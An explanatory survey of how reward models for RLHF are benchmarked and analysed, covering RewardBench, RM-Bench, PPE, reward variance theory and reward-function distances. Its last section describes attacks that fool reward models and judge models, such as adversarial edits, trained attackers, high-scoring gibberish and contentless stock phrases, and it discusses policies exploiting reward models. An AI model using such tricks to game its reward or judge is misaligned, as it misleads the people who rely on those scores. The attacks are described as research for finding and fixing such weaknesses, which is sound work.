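In March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models. It has four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected one. The accompanying paper describes the reasons for preferring one completion as subtle but verifiable. For example, a coding item pairs a correct program with one that contains a bug.

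Leading reward models now score too close together for the benchmark to distinguish them. Eight of the 11 models compared in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) average between 90% and 94%.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, identified another weakness in early benchmarks. Their makers often took the better completion from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote most of the completions on both sides, and the rejected ones contain errors that are easy to miss. One item asks about Schrödinger's cat:

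| Completion | Score from one reward model |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the second sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The reward model barely separated the first two completions, and it gave the highest score to the longer wrong answer.

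Every completion in RM-Bench comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the correct completion with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both completions have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct completion is more elaborate, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect completion is more elaborate.

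The best reward model when the benchmark launched, an early Skywork model, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where random guessing would score 50%. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored only 28.4%, so formatting and length usually outweighed correctness.

### PPE and RewardBench 2

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The votes cover more than 121 languages.

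The second part tests correctness. It contains 2,555 prompts from established benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, with 32 completions for each prompt, all from the same language model. In a typical item, the prompt is a programming task and some of the completions pass its tests. Frick and colleagues measure how often a reward model scores a correct completion above an incorrect one. They also use the reward model to select the best of k completions, for k from 1 to 32. On the programming tasks, many reward models selected worse completions as k grew, which is over-optimisation on a small scale.

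*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents Ai2 researchers' successor to the first benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six categories: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users. In every category except ties, the reward model must score the one correct completion above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

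One mathematics item is about classifying a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct completion describes it as acute and scalene. The other three describe it as obtuse, and two of them include the statement that 80° is more than 90°.

The ties category covers questions with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a gap larger than the spread among the correct answers' scores. A reward model that strongly favoured "red" over "green" could teach a policy to stop giving varied answers.

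Some of the highest recent scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general language model reusable instructions and resources for judging answers. Lai and colleagues tested a range of language models as judges on the votes in PPE.

| Benchmark | Random guess | High score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 93.6% (2026) | BNBT-Reward, 8B |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 92.8% (2026) | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B |
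| PPE, human votes | 50% | 69.8% (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 69% (2024) | Athene-RM, 70B |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 85.0% (2026) | Skill-RM with Qwen3.5, 27B |

On RewardBench 2, the Skywork model scored 84.1%, but a one-point difference from another model means little, because chance alone contributes about one percentage point of error to an average over 1,865 prompts in six unequal categories. The error is larger within a single category. The precise instructions category has only 160 prompts, so two models could easily differ by five points there by chance.

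### Saturation and contamination

RM-Bench's top score rose from 70% to 93% in under two years, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart. Scores on PPE's human votes are much lower but may also be close to the highest achievable. Each item has a single vote, and Lai and colleagues found that nearly all the judges they tested scored between 60% and 70%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7%, well below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a higher score on the human votes may reflect better matching of the tastes of Chatbot Arena's visitors rather than better judgement.

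RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement, but scores depend on how researchers run it. Lai and colleagues split each four-completion item into three pairs and left out the ties category, and most of their judges scored about 90%. Scores on these pairs are not comparable to scores for picking the right completion out of four. A model with 90% accuracy on the pairs could pick the right completion anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, depending on whether its mistakes fall on different items or the same ones.

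Scores can also rise because a reward model was trained on the test data. Earlier benchmarks took many of their prompts from public tests of language models, and developers may have trained on the same prompts. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) raises contamination as a concern for any benchmark built from AI-generated data, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against 20 widely used tests and found no overlap, but the prompts have since become public. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPE could leak too. They can replace its votes with new ones from Chatbot Arena at any time, though scores on the old and new votes would not be directly comparable.

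Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on it, by keeping whichever changes raise the score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for models they had trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. The evidence of contamination is mostly indirect, and nobody has shown how many points contamination adds.

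### Policies judged by a crowd

A clean, difficult benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model only if its scores predict how good the trained policy will be. Frick and colleagues tested this by running the whole process with nine popular reward models, all of which had done well on the first RewardBench:

1. They sampled 16 completions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored them. Its favourite became the chosen completion, and another from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.
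3. They used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs.
4. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with some unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had a rating of 1216, and the worst had a rating of 1172. With that gap, the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The unmodified starting model was rated 1178, and four of the nine reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), brought no improvement over it.

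Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none). When Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak. Accuracy on the correctness tests predicted the ratings less well, and mathematics was the most useful of those tests. A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 language models overall had almost no relation to the ratings. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

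The 0.77 figure is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and because the researchers found it by comparing many metrics and categories. The negative result for RewardBench comes from models that all scored high on it, so it doesn't show that low scorers would have done as well.

The benchmark and the final ratings both used votes from the same website. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the metrics based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness metrics predicted them as well as before. Several of the researchers had also helped build Athene, whose two reward models took the top two places.

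The choice of DPO also matters because each reward model only ranked completions from the starting policy, so no policy could search for the reward model's errors during training. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

Liu, Yao and colleagues used PPO to test RM-Bench. They compared four reward models with the policies trained on them, using tests of mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for the first RewardBench, but neither was significant at the 5% level. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because code usually has a consistent style. Such choices can still make a correlation look stronger than it is.

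### Best-of-n and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 completions per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with only supervised training. They had 113 reward models pick the best completion on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its benchmark score. Factuality was the most predictive category overall, while the mathematics category was especially predictive of results on the mathematics and coding tests.

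This is the strongest evidence that any of these benchmarks predicts results after optimisation. However, the researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the completions. Stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on different tests were no longer correlated.

For PPO, they used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model, which began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests.

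| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, some of which the team had trained on reversed labels. Above a score of about 50, though, higher scores did not lead to better policies. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7.

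The three reward models that scored highest on the benchmark also performed best in best-of-n sampling, yet they barely improved the policy. The top one scored 72.9, but the policy trained with it averaged 54.5, only 0.4 points above the starting model. All three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, though both families descend from the same Llama base model and use the same tokens. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

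The two reward models in the last row started from the same Tulu model as the policy, but they were trained on Skywork's preference data, while PPO used Tulu's prompts. They did better than the Llama-based models but worse than the first group. Distribution shift is a plausible explanation for both results, but the experiment does not establish the cause. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank completions from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do.

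A mismatch between the model families of the reward model and the policy is not always harmful. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM reward model produced the third-best of the nine policies, even though the policy was a Llama model. A mismatch may matter less when the reward model only ranks a fixed set of samples, as in best-of-n sampling and that experiment's use of DPO.

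The Llama-based reward models also scored high on RM-Bench, both parts of PPE and the first RewardBench, so switching to another benchmark would not have helped. Across the 17 reward models, scores on the benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 or more, partly because the three poor models did badly on all of them. Averaging several benchmarks therefore gives a developer little new information about how a reward model will perform in PPO.

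Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. Their results show how good a policy can become if training stops at the right moment, but not how far it declines afterwards. Two reward models with the same reported result could differ greatly in how soon the policy starts to exploit them.

### Further tests in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly confirmed that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts how much a language model improves in reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and measured improvement with a gold reward model. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative.

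Noisy labels cannot explain this result, because the researchers used the same gold model to label the accuracy test and to measure the improvement. Unfamiliar prompts cannot explain it either, because the accuracy test used examples from the policy's training set. The researchers found similar trends when they measured accuracy with RewardBench 2, switched to a different gold model, or used a GPT model to judge the policies. They attribute the weak link between accuracy and improvement partly to accuracy counting all ranking errors equally, although some do no harm in training.

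Lai and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative reward models on three benchmarks and the quality of the policies trained with them. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. But they compared only a few reward models, including some they had trained to give sound reasons. On one benchmark, all the accuracies fell between 73% and 76%, which left little variation in accuracy to compare with policy quality.

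*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best results on Arena-Hard, even after a correction for style, while with the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. The reward models' scores on the first RewardBench broadly tracked quality, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

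The choice of statistic can also make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports an NDCG of 0.93 between its ranking of reward models and their ranking after PPO. NDCG measures how well two rankings match, giving most weight to the top of the list. The ordinary rank correlation for the same data is only 0.37. NDCG can be fairly high even when two rankings are almost uncorrelated. A rival benchmark with a rank correlation of 0.03 still had an NDCG of 0.66.

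### Choosing a reward model by its score

A developer can safely use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models. A very low score on RewardBench 2 predicts a bad policy, and running it on a typical 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes, far less than a PPO run.

For best-of-n sampling, choosing the reward model with the highest score in the relevant category is also reasonable. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, recommends using the second version this way for best-of-n sampling and data filtering. If the completions come from a much stronger model than Tulu 3 8B SFT, or if n is far above 16, the developer should first check the choice on a sample of their own prompts.

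For PPO and similar methods, a good score only makes a reward model a candidate for use. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. This means training a new reward model from the policy's own family, on prompts like those the policy will see. The benchmark can help with choices within that recipe. In their experiments, combining two preference datasets gave a higher average score than either alone for every starting model on which they tried all three options. A second pass through the data sometimes helped, although the usual practice is to stop after one.

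Even a benchmark score of 95% would be weak evidence about the text that a policy writes late in training. A developer who still has several candidate reward models should therefore train a small policy with each and evaluate the results at several points during training, using human judges or tests that do not use the reward model.

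## Reward variance and other measures beyond ranking accuracy

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. A reward model can rank every completion correctly but give such similar scores to the ones a policy usually writes that the policy learns very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem using reward variance and accuracy against the true reward.

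Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the completions a policy π is likely to write:

reward variance = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²], with y drawn from π

Here r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. The variance also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two completions drawn independently from the policy. It depends on both the policy and the reward model.

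### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible completions. The first policy almost never writes D, while the second writes all four equally often.

| Completion | True reward | Score | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | about 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | about 1/3 | 1/4 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.01 | about 1/3 | 1/4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | one in a million | 1/4 |

The reward model ranks all six pairs correctly, but its reward variance is 0.00007 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second, about 2,800 times as much.

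To see the effect on training, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each completion, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Ignoring the KL penalty, policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, change each logit in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

For the first policy, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.0033 and D's at 0.000001. Training on the true reward would raise A's logit 50 times faster. For the second policy, D's logit rises at a rate of 0.19.

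The low variance slows learning, but it need not make the final policy worse. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, the first policy would write D 99.8% of the time if it reached the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Reaching that solution is difficult because the policy initially writes D only about once in a million completions.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which fits the finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

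### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues prove three main results, all of which assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. Real training instead estimates gradients from samples.

The first result gives a minimum time t for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount:

t ≥ constant / V^(1/3)

V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and to policies that generate one token at a time, as language models do. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum completion length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. That sensitivity could in theory grow during training and offset the low variance. The bound gives only a minimum time,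 so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

The second result is that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In the proof, the inaccurate model scores one very good completion far above the rest and reverses the order of all the others. The time the policy takes to learn is then inversely proportional to its initial probability of writing the good completion. The proof assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for each completion, as in the example. Its guarantee of fast learning also requires a small KL penalty.

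The theorem shows only that such reward models exist. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem also concerns the time to reach a given gain, whereas an inaccurate reward model is usually easier to exploit if training continues.

The third result, also for tabular policies, is that the best reward model depends on the policy. The proof uses two good completions and two reward models, each of which gives 1 to one of the good completions and −1 to everything else. A policy that often writes the first completion learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second completion. Both policies start with the same average true reward, so a difference in ability cannot explain the result.

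Therefore, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This might be another reason, besides distribution shift, why the top-scoring reward models that Malik and colleagues tested did poorly in PPO.

### Why rescaling is not enough

Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the reward variance by 10,000. In the example, the first policy's variance rises to 0.68, but the second policy's variance rises by the same factor and is still 2,800 times as large as the first's. Under the first policy, A's logit still rises about 3,300 times faster than D's. Razin and colleagues warn that when the gradient is small, sampling noise can dominate the gradient estimate, and rescaling amplifies that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

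GRPO already rescales scores by dividing them by their standard deviation within each group of completions. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this as an automatic adjustment of the step size. For a group containing A, B and C, the scores 0.01, 0 and −0.01 become 1.2, 0 and −1.2, the same values the true rewards would produce. Small gaps between scores are therefore harmless if the scores are exact, but if a score is wrong by 0.02, the division turns that error into a full-sized training signal. The division also doesn't help the policy find D.

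Verifiable rewards often take only two values, so their variance depends on how often the policy succeeds. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for a version of GRPO without a KL penalty and with rewards of 1 or −1, the size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its group's rewards. With 16 attempts, the standard deviation is 1 if eight succeed, 0.48 if one succeeds and 0 if all or none do. The paper's method therefore gives more attempts to prompts with mixed results. *MMR1* (2025) selects prompts in a similar way, based on a proof that the expected improvement from a simple policy gradient method is at least a constant times a prompt's reward variance.

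*ReDit* (2025) describes adding random noise to the rewards to increase their variance, and reports faster training and better models. The theorems above do not explain this benefit, because noise that averages to zero and is independent of the completion leaves the exact gradient unchanged. Any improvement must come from how training uses samples.

### Experiments on variance

Razin and colleagues tested their theory using an open reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy. They made a sixth by shrinking ArmoRM's own scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with each reward model using RLOO. This policy gradient method compares each completion's score with those of other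 completions for the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's text | Accuracy on other models' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy's own pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, 50% policy's own pairs | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, 0% policy's own pairs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, partly shrunk | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

All the scores are on a common scale, with a total variance of 1 across prompts and completions, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of the variation between completions for the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in ArmoRM's scores was between prompts, which gives the policy no information about which answer is better.

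The partly shrunk model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did, as expected, because it gave almost no signal on half the prompts. The stronger result is that a proxy raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did for the first couple of epochs, even though ArmoRM was the true reward in this experiment. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the proxies than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

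The researchers repeated the experiment in three other settings. The table gives correlations with the gains after one epoch. Each correlation is based on only six reward models.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
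| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward model's data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Reward variance predicted the proxy gain well in most of the four settings, but it strongly predicted the true gain only in the first. Averaging variance with accuracy worked better in all four. In the last setting, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference between them.

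### One reward model, different policies

Razin and colleagues tested the third theorem by training six policies with four public reward models. The largest reward model had 8 billion parameters, and the largest policies had about 3 billion. The table shows the gain in true reward, again measured with ArmoRM.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma, 2B | GRM-Llama, 3B | RM-Tulu, 8B | RM-Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
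| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

High reward variance isn't enough to ensure a large gain in true reward. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but its gain in true reward was always the lowest or second lowest. On Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the proxy reward by 0.87, about twice as much as GRM-Llama did, but raised the true reward less. It ranked only 67% of that policy's completions correctly, compared with 76% for GRM-Llama.

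The evidence that different policies need different reward models is weaker. A different reward model worked best for each of the three smaller policies, although the top two were nearly tied on Pythia-1B. GRM-Llama worked best for all three larger policies. With GRPO instead, the best reward model for the smaller policies again varied, but the four results on Llama-3.2-1B were too close to separate. In practice, changing the policy had a much milder effect than the theorem shows is possible.

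### Which ranking errors do harm

Shang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended the theory from the spread of scores to errors in individual scores. A wrong score matters little if the policy almost never produces the completion. It also usually matters little if the score is below the policy's average, because training then lowers the completion's probability. The exception is a wrongly low score for one of the best completions.

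Some reward model errors can even help training. Suppose the best completion deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8 and all others deserve −1. If the policy writes the mediocre completion much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first makes it write the mediocre one almost every time. The rewards it receives then barely vary, so learning stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre completion −1 avoids this delay. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simplified policy in which learning about one completion has no direct effect on the others.

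The same effect can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes taught the policy to satisfy only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers taught it to satisfy both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so the right choice depends on what the policy can already do.

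They also proposed a harm-aware version of accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

r(rejected) < max(r(chosen), r̄)

One alternative to ordinary accuracy does not count a ranking error if the rejected completion scores below the starting policy's average. It usually predicted gains in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with those gains were still below 0.4. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set.

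### Distances between whole reward functions

Before RLHF became common for language models, researchers had looked for a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and by potential shaping, which adds

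γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The function Φ gives each state a value, and γ is the discount factor. In the thermostat example, a designer could pay the agent for reaching 69°F and charge it for leaving. The payments cancel over time, so the best policy stays the same.

EPIC first removes any shaping by adjusting each reward for the average rewards available from the states before and after the move. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of moves:

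distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other is at most proportional to K times this distance. K measures how much more often some move occurs under the optimal policies than in the sample, so it resembles the coverage constant in the regret bound for RLHF.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that this guarantee is too weak because EPIC's bound also grows with the overall size of the reward, which can be huge even if all policies earn nearly the same total. They define a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that also ignore changes to the rewards for different outcomes of an action if the action's average reward stays the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

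A small STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Regret here is the true reward lost when a developer moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. It is measured as a share of the range in true reward between the best and worst policies. Regret is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times the distance. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

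In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Larger environments require estimating the distance from samples, and these estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, although the true distance was zero. Their estimates still put the tested rewards in the expected order.

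The same idea is simpler for single-turn RLHF, where a developer would subtract each prompt's average score, divide by the overall spread and compare the results. Two reward models are then equivalent if one model's score gaps within each prompt are all the same positive multiple of the other's. This is also the condition for a proxy to be unhackable.

Such a distance can miss low variance because it ignores scale. In the four-completion example, the EPIC formula gives a distance of 0.33 between the scores and the true rewards if all four completions count equally. Weighting them by how often the first policy writes them reduces the distance to only 0.06, although that policy learns very slowly. More generally, Shang and colleagues point out that these distances don't account for how policy gradient training works.

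A larger obstacle is that measuring a reward model's distance from the true reward requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods and trusting the larger groups more, but reward models can share mistakes, such as a preference for longer summaries. The comparison also needs a sample of text broad enough to cover what the policy may later write, but a broad sample includes text on which the scores are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this problem in EPIC, which evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution.

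### What a developer can compute before training

| Measure | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | training prompts and samples from the starting policy | whether the score gaps are correct |
| Accuracy on the policy's own completions | the same, plus preference labels | the size of the gaps |
| Harm-aware accuracy | labelled pairs and samples from the starting policy | much of what determines the final result |
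| Distance between two reward models | text for both to score | errors they share |
| Distance from the true reward | the true reward | how fast the policy will learn |

Reward variance takes the least work to measure because it needs no labels. Razin and colleagues estimated it from 500 prompts with ten completions each. To compare several reward models, a developer must put their scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects the result. The developer could then label pairs of the same completions to check whether a reward model with high variance scores good answers above bad ones or, like RM-Gemma, often does the reverse.

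The theorems give no practical threshold for acceptable variance, since their constants are hard to determine for a large network. The measurement also describes only the starting policy. As training concentrates the policy on fewer kinds of answer, the variance can fall, so a reward model's initially strong signal may weaken.

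## Searching for exploitable errors before training

Accuracy and reward variance are both averaged over many completions, so a reward model can do well on both and still badly overrate a few kinds of text. Policy training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, so developers have good reason to look for these errors before training. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues observed that people scrutinised finished language models heavily, even holding public events to try to make them misbehave, but paid very little attention to the reward models behind them. Researchers have since looked for errors by rewording completions, searching automatically for bad text with high scores, submitting empty answers to judge models and examining reward models' internal representations.

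### Rewording tests

A change that keeps a completion's meaning should keep its score, though a clumsy change may deserve a slightly lower one. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) therefore usually changed both completions in a pair in the same way and checked whether the reward model still preferred the right one. They applied 28 kinds of change to the first RewardBench. Some followed fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech recognition mistakes. The rest were specific to code, mathematics or safety.

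They tested ten leading reward models, seven scalar and three generative. Accuracy fell substantially for both types, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark's mathematics items always put the correct solution's answer in a box and the incorrect one's under a heading. One of the changes swapped the two formats, which could cut accuracy from more than 95% to 73%. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so a ranking by benchmark score may partly reflect how well each model fits the benchmark's format.

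Even when a change to the text did not alter which of two completions scored higher, their scores often shifted a lot, which could make reinforcement learning less stable. But a rewording test covers only the changes its designers thought of, and some of those, such as encoding the prompt with a simple cipher, are unlikely to occur in policy training.

### Automated search

An automated search uses the reward model's scores to decide what to try next. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) made small, successive edits to rejected completions from RewardBench 2. They used only prompts for which every reward model in the study had originally ranked the chosen completion first. At each step, their program scored 256 edited versions and kept the 16 highest-scoring ones, for up to 512 steps. The search succeeded if an edited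 version outscored the chosen completion.

Against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the search succeeded 93% of the time with simple typing errors and word changes, and 95% with token swaps guided by the model's gradients. It succeeded 99% of the time with plausible substitutions suggested by another language model, and needed only about 49 steps on average. These figures assume that the edited completion is still the worse of the two, although a substituted word could occasionally correct a mistake.

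Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a language model to write whole completions that fool a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

attack reward = r₁(x, y) − λ·r₂(x, y)

Here r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, r₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. The formula applies only if r₁ is above the average for an ordinary model's completions; otherwise, the attacker receives a lower reward. A completion with a high r₁ and a very low r₂ is probably bad, so the search needs no human labels.

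People then judged 50 pairs per method. The table shows how often they preferred the completion that the reward model had scored lower.

| Reward model | Synonym swaps | Over-optimised policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The first overrated answers that repeated the prompt, the second overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so a developer has to search each reward model separately. Replacing the human judges with a language model can also hide these weaknesses. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Because Adv-RM depends on disagreement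 between two reward models, it can miss errors that both share.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues removed the second reward model and the requirement to write readable text. To find high-scoring gibberish, they passed an attacker's output through a fixed mapping that turned fluent writing into nonsense by replacing its tokens with others. The attacker learned only from the scores this nonsense received. With one mapping, the average score started at −18, but by the end of training all 800 test outputs outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Two mappings also worked against a Qwen-based reward model, with success rates of 98% and 93%.

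In one version of the attack, the full 2,048 tokens of gibberish scored above 30 on average, but the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7, below GPT-5's average of 17.5. A search limited to short text would have missed this error.

### Empty and formulaic answers

Some judge models decide whether a policy's answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. To probe such a judge, a researcher submits the same contentless answer to many problems and counts how often the judge accepts it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes two kinds of contentless answer that judges wrongly accept, which are bare symbols and stock phrases that announce reasoning without giving any. Judges usually accept the stock phrases more often. The paper also reports that adding suitable examples to a judge's training data greatly reduces these errors.

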